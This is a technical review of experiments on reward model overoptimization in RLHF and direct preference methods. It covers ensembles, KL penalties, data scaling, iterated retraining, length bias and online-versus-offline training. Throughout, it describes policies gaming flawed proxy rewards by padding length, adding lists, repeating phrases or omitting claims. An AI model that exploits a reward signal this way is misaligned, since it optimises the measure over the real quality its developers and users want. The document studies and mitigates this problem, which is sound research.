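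They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. With clean labels, they had difficulty observing any fall in gold reward under best-of-n, so they used noisy labels to make it easier to see. PPO overoptimized with both clean and noisy labels. A best-of-n experiment with clean labels and a modest n could therefore show no overoptimization even when PPO would overoptimize the same reward model.

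When 25% of labels are flipped at random, the better response is still labelled as preferred three times out of four, so a reward model could recover the right ranking with unlimited data. The harm presumably comes from finite data, where the model fits some of the wrong labels.

Among five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, though the differences in loss were small.

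### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

If reward models with similar losses make different mistakes, combining them might cancel some of the mistakes out. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data. The members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. There were three ways to combine their scores:

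- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst-case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the deduction.

Suppose four members give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the worst case is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score is 1 when λ = 0.5. A second response gets 2.5 from every member, so it scores 2.5 under all three rules. The mean ranks the first response higher because of one member's high score, while the other two rules rank the second higher.

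In best-of-n sampling, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring removed all visible overoptimization, with or without label noise. Mean scoring still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

For PPO, the same two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented overoptimization without notably lowering the gold reward. This result held when a run with noisy labels continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and it lost a significant part of the gain in gold reward as a result.

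With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised their mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. This shows that PPO exploited the mean by moving towards responses that some members scored far higher than others did.

Ensembles were thus enough for best-of-n, while PPO also needed a KL penalty. But the best-of-n experiments stopped at a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, whereas the PPO plots extended to 150. The PPO figure also came from a different estimator, half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which matches the KL divergence only when the policies are close. Best-of-n might also have needed more than an ensemble at a much larger n, but testing this would have taken too much compute. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 GPU-hours.

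The outputs suggest that distance explains only part of the difference between best-of-n and PPO. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n with a single reward model returned one sentence with an irrelevant claim about flights from San Francisco. PPO returned a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub and a popular destination. PPO can train the policy to repeat itself like this routinely, whereas best-of-n can only choose among n responses from the reference policy.

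### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can detect an error only when its members disagree about it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much members disagree. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The members of a "finetune ensemble" shared a pretrained model, while the members of a "pretrain ensemble" each had their own.

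People provided the preferences, which covered Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data, so it was less independent than a gold model that defines the labels.

Reward models of the same size had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point, but their scores diverged on summaries selected by best-of-n sampling. When each of the 25 largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35, all up from 0.67 for a single random summary. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary only 26% of the time.

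Even the least favourable of these scores kept rising up to n = 64. The gap between the scores widened, so best-of-n was exploiting errors, but the errors had not yet outweighed the gains. Selections by pretrain ensembles beat the reference policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 85.3% for single models.

With PPO, the judge's score fell outright. The table shows the dialogue scores for the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) as the KL penalty weakens. The ensembles use mean scoring, and each entry comes from a separate run trained roughly to convergence.

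| KL penalty | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell at the weakest penalty. With the larger reward models, pretrain ensembles' scores did not fall at any penalty tested. The PPO runs showed more overoptimization when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, than when judged by the T5 model. Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues.

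Their scores also qualify Gao and colleagues' finding that PPO reaches a higher peak than best-of-n. On summaries with the largest single reward models, the best PPO run scored 1.73 and best-of-64 scored 0.59. With the smallest, best-of-64 did better, scoring −0.24 against −0.40 for the best PPO run. These scores are not true maximums, because PPO tried only five penalty strengths and best-of-n stopped at 64 samples. Still, PPO's advantage seems to depend on a reward model good enough to withstand PPO's optimization.

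All members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After PPO training against a pretrain ensemble, roughly 50% of responses did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. In a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduced the chance of an error. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement could not prevent them.

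Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only in the PPO runs, but best-of-n could exploit some of them too. If a reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, there would be a 99.5% chance of at least one list among 64 independent samples, and best-of-n would nearly always return a list if the reward model strongly favoured them. Best-of-n is less likely to exploit a habit that the reference policy almost never shows.

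Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how unfamiliar PPO's responses became, which Gao and colleagues had not done. They trained a model to predict the next token, or word fragment, in the reward model's training data, and called a response "unsupported" if it contained a token that this model ruled out at that point. The share of unsupported responses grew during PPO training. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.10% involving unsupported ones.

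This fits the view that gold reward falls because the policy moves away from text like the reward model's training data. The accuracies alone don't prove it, because PPO had selected all of these responses for high proxy reward, which favours responses that the proxy overrates. Dai and colleagues provided stronger evidence by altering PPO to assign low value to unsupported tokens. Gold reward then kept rising, even at KL divergences where it had begun to fall in runs with an ordinary KL penalty. Most of the other methods they tried, including ensembles of four reward models, still overoptimized. Distance from the reference policy was therefore a poor guide to overoptimization, because a policy could move far from the reference while still producing text that the reward model could score reliably.

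### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they increased n up to 8,192 on 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached. They then repeated the test with exponential tilting.

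Under both methods, the peak gain in gold reward closely followed

peak gain = a + b·√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The fit explained 95–99% of the variance (R²) across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The practical message is one of steeply diminishing returns: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

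The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels under best-of-n, √(log M) fitted with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for plain log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over this range of M, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. For the larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root.

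The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the wider variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts might help much less.

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons to learn from can gain at most

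σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Roughly, the law is the square root of min(log M, K), so whichever of the two resources is scarcer sets the limit.

The part that depends on data can be explained by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other responses, so their expected quality is only average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws is about σ·√(2 log m) above the average.

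The theorem sets a ceiling on gold reward but does not predict a fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy to show that a policy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. The proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that learns only from those comparisons, the average gold reward equals the average proxy reward, so optimising the proxy harder can stop helping but can't lower the average gold reward. In this model, a KL budget much above log(pM) adds little gold reward, and it can reduce gold reward only if the proxy is miscalibrated.

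The close agreement between best-of-n and tilting is also weak evidence about PPO. Tilting only reweighted the pool of 8,192 responses that best-of-n chose from, and even putting all the weight on one response would give a KL divergence of only log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. PPO changes the policy and then samples from it, so it can produce responses outside any such pool. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

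Evidence on GRPO is also indirect. This newer policy-gradient method scores each output against the average of a group of outputs for the same prompt. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) applied it to image generators without a KL penalty and combined three other image-quality models into a "gold score", set to 1 for the original generator. The gold score fell to 0.84 after training on a test of whether images match their descriptions and to 0.88 after training on rendering text correctly. It rose to 1.16 after training on PickScore, a model of human preferences. No gold model had labelled the training data for these proxies, so the two declines may partly reflect differences between what the proxies and the gold score measure. For example, an image can contain the right words and still look bad.

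### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest responses. They predicted that k rounds of retraining over a total distance d would add β·d·log k to the gold reward under PPO. A second round would add 0.69·β·d, a third another 0.41·β·d and a fourth another 0.29·β·d.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with the AlpacaFarm gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL under every scheme that restarted each round from the reference policy.

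More data explains only part of this improvement. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, and by the fourth round that meant four times as much data. But training each one on only the latest 1,000 prompts, the same amount of data as in the first round, also gave a large improvement. The responses to those prompts came from a policy that PPO had already optimised, so fresh comparisons evidently help by covering the kind of text that PPO produces.

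Most schemes gained little after the third round, a pattern that only loosely resembles the shrinking increments of log k. The most successful scheme returned to the reference policy each round, so its distances did not add up as the formula requires. Its pooled data also gave each new reward model more to learn from, which could change α and β.

The scheme closest to the formula's assumptions, which started each round from the previous round's policy, did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves few alternatives for PPO to reinforce even when the new reward model is better. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized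 badly did not recover.

These runs do not refute the prediction, because the formula describes many short rounds that share a fixed total distance, and each round here continued well past the peak in gold reward. The runs do show that new preference data repairs the reward model but not a policy that has already overoptimized. Best-of-n avoids that problem because it does not change the policy's weights, so it can use a better reward model immediately.

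## Experiments on direct preference methods

Quality also rises and then falls under direct preference methods, even without a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues observed this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, often within the first pass through the preference data. Experiments on newer models mostly show the same pattern, although the decline is sometimes later or milder.

### Sixty-three training runs on summaries

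The main experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned to summarise from examples, and the result served as the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested all 63 combinations of the three sizes, three loss functions and seven values of β. Each run made one pass, or epoch, through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. At several points during each run, the model summarised 256 posts that were not in the training data, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the ones in the dataset.

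A win rate near 50% measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and each combination of settings had only one run, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little. The main evidence is that the same curve shape recurs across loss functions and model sizes.

Under all three loss functions, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Small values of β let the policy move far from the reference, and most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small β did best about 25% of the way through the epoch. By then the model had trained on about 23,000 pairs in 180 updates. The learning rate was still rising during the first 150 updates, so the win rate began to fall soon after the learning rate reached its full value.

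The decline began before any preference pair was repeated in training, so it also can't be explained by memorisation of repeated examples, which often makes models worse on new data in supervised learning.

Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar hump when they used DPO and SLiC to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summarization.

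### Loss function and model size

DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO ended at a lower KL for the same β and lost less quality, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimization. A likely reason is that only the IPO loss pulls a pair's z back down when it exceeds 1. Since z = β·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the pair's two log-ratios, IPO's target for Δ is 1/β, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 100 nats when β is 0.01. Under SLiC, a pair whose z has passed 1 no longer contributes to the updates, but updates from other pairs can still increase its z.

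Some of IPO's apparent resistance to overoptimization may only reflect that its policies stayed closer to the reference, which gave them less chance to pass their peak win rate. Showing that IPO is more robust would require its win rate to hold up at KL divergences where DPO's has already fallen, but IPO's runs generally ended at lower divergences.

Model size had a large effect on overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference under the same settings, had the lowest win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that PPO policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL, while larger reward models delayed the peak. The two results are compatible because a direct method uses one network as both the policy and the implicit reward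 model. Making the policy larger also makes the reward model larger, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

### Which curve fits the decline

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues used for PPO, d·(α − β·log d), where α and β are fitted coefficients and β is not the KL penalty. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. This result may not mean that direct methods obey the same law as reinforcement learning, though a survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), describes DPO's overoptimization patterns as "identical".

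The fit does not support such a strong claim. A quadratic in KL is a weak alternative to compare against because, written in terms of d, it is a·d² − b·d⁴, which is flat near the reference policy. The best-of-n and PPO formulas both rise from the start. Rafailov and colleagues also report that a quadratic in d fits about as well as the PPO formula, and a quadratic in d is the best-of-n formula, d·(α − β·d). The data show a hump when plotted against d, but they don't show whether it follows the PPO formula or the best-of-n formula.

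A rough calculation shows why the curves are hard to tell apart. If both formulas peak at the same KL, with a win rate 20 points above the reference policy's, they differ by only about 2 points at a quarter of the peak KL and at twice the peak KL. That is less than the standard error of a single measurement. The gap grows to 12 points at four times the peak KL, so only runs far past the peak could show which formula fits better.

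Even those runs would be hard to interpret. A win rate can't go below zero, so its curve must eventually flatten however bad the summaries become, which could make a steep decline in quality resemble the gentler PPO curve. Both formulas also equal zero at the reference policy, whose win rate is above zero, so each needs an added constant to describe win rates.

DPO has no separate proxy reward to plot, so these experiments also cannot show whether the methods reach similar gold reward at equal proxy reward, as best-of-n and PPO roughly do.

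### Length

Response length is the best-known feature that direct methods exaggerate. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' responses kept getting longer during training, even after their win rate had stopped improving. To test whether length explained the rise and fall in win rate, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction.

The correction subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for each token in the response. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty adds λ·(|y_w| − |y_l|) to z, where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. If labellers preferred the longer response, z is already above zero when training starts, so the loss does less to raise that response's probability.

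With the length correction, win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. The corrected model had a higher win rate than the standard model when the comparison accounted for length, but a lower ordinary win rate at low KL. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the correction might even make overoptimization worse.

They also measured how closely the implicit reward followed response length. For each model, they fitted log(π/π_ref) as a multiple of length, using the model's own responses to new prompts. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on the simplest features of the preference data.

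The R² is an imperfect measure of length bias. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and on the policy's own responses the terms are positive on average because their average is a KL divergence. Longer responses would therefore tend to have larger log-ratios even if the policy had no length bias. Differences in R² between models are more informative than the R² of any one model.

If the hypothesis is right, length matters most at small KL divergences, where the win rate is often still rising. Length is then unlikely to be the only cause of the later decline, which is consistent with the decline remaining after correcting for length.

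### Loss, accuracy and falling likelihoods

A developer who trains with DPO can monitor the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither helped to identify the best policies. Accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the correlation was weak and positive, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

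Part of the problem with the loss is that it depends on β and Δ only through their product, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains. A run with β = 0.01 and a gap Δ of 100 nats has the same loss as one with β = 0.02 and a gap of 50 nats, although the first policy has separated the responses twice as far.

Kruzhilov produced such a pair of runs with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several language models. The learning rates were 0.001 and 0.0005, with β set so that β times the learning rate was the same in both runs. The validation losses were nearly equal, but one policy had about three times the KL divergence of the other. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset,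 the same setup gave a tenfold difference in KL.

This can't explain why accuracy is uninformative, since accuracy depends only on whether Δ is positive, not on β. A more likely reason is that accuracy is measured on the responses in the dataset, while the win rate is measured on responses the policy generates, and the preference pairs provide little information about those.

During DPO training, the log probability of the preferred responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. This can happen while the policy improves, even though it looks alarming. The loss permits a fall in both because it depends only on the difference between them. Some decline is expected when the reference policy has already been trained on the preferred responses, because the average decline then approximates the KL divergence from the reference to the new policy, which cannot be negative.

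Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this fall in likelihood and got the same kind of hump as before. The win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only after their likelihood had fallen past a certain point, so a fall in likelihood is not in itself a sign of failure.

### A gold-model test and importance sampling

In the Pythia experiments, people supplied the preferences and GPT-4 judged the results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used one gold model for both. This model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, agreed with 75.2% of held-out preferences. It labelled pairs of Reddit summaries for training and later compared the trained policy's summaries with the preferred ones in the data. The researchers trained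 the policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, for two epochs at three values of β, with three random seeds.

At the loosest setting, β = 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Versions with a length correction or an extra supervised loss also overoptimized. A mismatched judge, an old model or a single lucky seed therefore do not fully explain the early peak. The shape of the curve is still unsettled, because Nguyen and colleagues also reported win rates, using the gold scores only to decide which summary won.

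Their explanation concerns how the DPO loss restrains the policy. Near the start of training, when z is small, the loss for a pair is approximately

log 2 − (β/2)·Δ + (β²/8)·Δ²

The term in Δ widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and the term in Δ² limits it. If the current policy had generated the responses, the squared term would on average change the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. But the pairs are fixed, so as the policy moves away from the reference, the squared term constrains it on responses it has become unlikely to generate and constrains it less elsewhere.

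Nguyen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a technique that reweights samples from one distribution so that they stand in for samples from another. They multiplied the loss for each pair by

w = ( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) · ( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

This gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. It assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. The weights can become enormous, so they also set a cap on w. (The printed formula takes the larger of w and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller.)

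With β = 0.01, the reweighted version of DPO settled at d ≈ 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats) and did not decline. With β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods did and had a higher win rate, so the weights don't simply act as a stronger penalty.

The falling likelihoods help explain the stability. If both responses in a pair drop to a tenth of their reference probability, w is 0.01 and the pair has almost no effect on the policy. As this happens to more pairs, training slows to a halt without anyone choosing a stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

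The benefit was smaller in ordinary use. After one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue data with β = 0.05, the reweighted version won 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons and standard DPO won 71.1%. In the same test, the ranking of standard DPO and DPO with a length correction depended on the judge. According to a trained reward model, the length-corrected version won 83.9% of comparisons, against 81.8% for standard DPO. According to GPT-4, it won only 58.0%, against 71.1% for standard DPO.

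### Adapting the KL penalty

Other researchers have tried to reduce overoptimization by changing β during training. A smaller β usually lets the policy move further from the reference, but Kruzhilov shows that this relationship can fail to hold when β is very small.

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size β·σ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start of training. Lowering β therefore loosens the penalty but also shrinks the updates. If training effectively stops once the slope falls below some small value τ, the gap ends at

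Δ = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1)

For β at or below 2τ, the policy never leaves the reference. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values. In runs on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent, the KL reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it hardly rose at the smallest β. Optimisers that rescale their updates, such as AdamW, partly hide the effect. The KL that a given β allows therefore also depends on the optimiser and learning rate.

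Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose a separate β for every preference pair. Their method, ε-DPO, works as follows:

1. Estimate how the policy would behave with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger β, by combining the outputs of the current and reference policies. This needs no extra training.
2. If the preferred response stands out more clearly as β falls, use the smaller β for this pair. If it stands out more clearly as β rises, use the larger one. Otherwise leave β alone.
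3. After each batch, set the new starting β to the average of the values used.

In practice, pairs that the policy has trouble ranking tend to get a larger β. A larger β also increases the size of the update, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so the method changes both the weight of each pair and the strength of the penalty.

ε-DPO was tested on Gemma 2 with Anthropic's dialogue data, using four starting values of β and another model, PairRM, as the judge. Its best win rate was higher than standard DPO's. TR-DPO, which repeatedly moves the reference policy towards the current one, drifted further from the original reference and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

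A second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues trained it further on UltraFeedback and tested it after every fifth of an epoch. Its KL and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose together, without the early peak seen with Pythia. However, all of these runs used ε-DPO, so they don't show whether standard DPO would have peaked early on the same model.

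*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a different part of the loss. It starts from SimPO, which replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. AlphaDPO varies this margin from pair to pair, according to how far the policy has already separated the two responses relative to the reference model. Across the four checkpoints tested, performance still fell as KL grew, but only modestly.

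### Results on newer models

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that standard DPO overoptimizes on newer models, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Each model's win rate against its own starting version on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not give the best checkpoint, which agrees with the weak link between loss and quality in the Pythia runs.

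Their remedy resembles the worst-case reward ensembles that Coste and colleagues used. It splits the preference data among several DPO policies and generates text using the lowest probability that any of them gives. With two policies for Zephyr and Mistral and three for Llama, the win rate rose and then stayed level. Adding more policies made Zephyr and Mistral worse, because each policy had less data to learn from.

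| Experiment | Model and data | When quality began to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries | After about 25% of an epoch, with small β |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | After 30–40% of the data, with β = 0.01 |
| Barla and colleagues | Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3.1 (7–8B), UltraFeedback | After the first few epochs |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with ε-DPO, UltraFeedback | Not within the epoch |

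Both early peaks come from experiments on Reddit summaries, a single narrow task, while UltraFeedback covers a wide range of instructions. The data may therefore matter as much as the model's age or size. But the experiments also differ in learning rate, β and judge, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. The fraction of an epoch completed is also a poor measure of optimisation, because doubling the learning rate can move a policy further with the same number of preference pairs.

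The later declines may also have a different cause. After several epochs the model has seen every pair more than once, so memorisation could have contributed to the drop that Barla and colleagues observed. It could not have caused the drop within the first epoch of the Pythia runs.

IPO's resistance to overoptimization has not made it reliably better than DPO on newer models. For Llama 3, Lee and colleagues list length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 40.3% for DPO and 35.6% for IPO, up from 26.0% before preference training. For Mistral 7B, they list 26.8% for DPO and 20.3% for IPO, whereas Wu and colleagues report 20.3% for DPO and 22.3% for IPO. A method that declines less can still peak lower, and whether DPO or IPO scores higher seems to depend on the settings.

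## Direct comparisons of online and offline training

PPO is an online method because it trains on responses sampled from the current policy, while standard DPO is offline because it trains on responses from a fixed dataset. Separate papers use different models, data and judges, so comparing their results can't show how much this difference matters. Several groups have therefore run both kinds of training on the same task. Online training usually performed better, but PPO did worse than DPO when it badly overoptimized its reward model.

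### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, so only the source of the responses differed. Their gold model had 11 billion parameters and compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one. They used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

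The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. Online training first used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model. The current policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy selected the better one, and the IPO loss updated the policy. Both policies therefore depended on the same gold labels, but the online policy learned from them only through an imperfect proxy. The policies and proxies each had 770 million parameters.

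The gold model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 training prompts with those of a fixed baseline. As KL increased, win rate rose and then fell under both online and offline training. At equal KL, the online policy generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues matched the policies by KL, but online training's higher peak doesn't depend on that choice. Extra tuning or training steps can't explain the peak, because the online runs used one group of settings and 4,000 updates, while the offline results pooled three learning rates, three values of β and up to 20,000 updates. Matching by compute would favour offline training, which doesn't generate responses or train a preference model. Matching by proxy score would mean little, since the offline policy never optimises the proxy.

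### Which responses help offline training

Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run, because the new policy starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. In random order, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the results came close to those of online training. Light shuffling did no harm. So on most of the datasets, to match online training, the policy had to see the responses at roughly the stage of training when it would have written them.

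Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. The researchers generated pairs with the final online policy, labelled them with the gold model, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy improved only slightly on the reference policy and performed far worse than the policy that had generated its data. The theory behind IPO predicts an improvement over the policy that generated the data, but it assumes that this policy gives every possible response some probability. In practice, the pairs cover only a small part of the responses a model can generate.

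Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the reference policy, because the policy then learned about text it was likely to generate early in training. The original datasets were hard to improve on for the same reason, since the reference policy had already trained on their responses.

The online policies generated better responses than the offline policies, but they ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. The proxy preference model was more accurate than either, but its accuracy on the online policy's responses fell as training went on, which may partly explain why online training overoptimized.

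Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response. Online training kept its lead on most datasets, though not on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of the rejected response. Larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

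### PPO against DPO

Tang and colleagues did not test PPO, but *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared it with DPO on dialogue and programming tasks. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored their responses with a reward model that neither method had trained against. The average score was 0.718 for PPO, 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the supervised starting model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

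The difference was larger on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases. Such a reward is nearly perfect, so the result is weak evidence of how PPO performs with a flawed reward model.

PPO's lead on code also depended on tuning. The table shows the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved on APPS, another programming benchmark. Iterative DPO, which is partly online, repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains the model on them.

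| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO with a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a slowly moving reference policy as well | 44.4% |

An "advantage" is PPO's estimate of how much better an output was than expected, and normalising puts these estimates on a common scale. Without these changes, PPO would have done worse than iterative DPO on this task. On dialogue, even untuned PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO.

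DPO was sensitive to a mismatch between its training data and its starting model. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, DPO gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. First training that model on safe responses from the dataset raised the figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although PPO's answers were much more helpful. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data should resemble what the policy already generates.

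Xu and colleagues compared finished models without matching KL, training steps or proxy score. PPO's lead might shrink if DPO's final checkpoint was worse than an earlier one, as often happened in the Pythia experiments. The lead is less likely to disappear on SafeRLHF, where the difference was very large.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same preference pairs for both methods. PPO did better on average, by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but it was 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. The ranking can therefore depend on which abilities the evaluation covers, apart from any effect of matching the models by KL.

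Dai and colleagues found the opposite ranking. DPO won 62% of comparisons with standard PPO and 66% with the starting model. They attribute this to severe overoptimization by PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Altering PPO to penalise unfamiliar tokens reversed the result, and DPO won only 26% of comparisons with this version. The altered PPO did better because it was better at avoiding text that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

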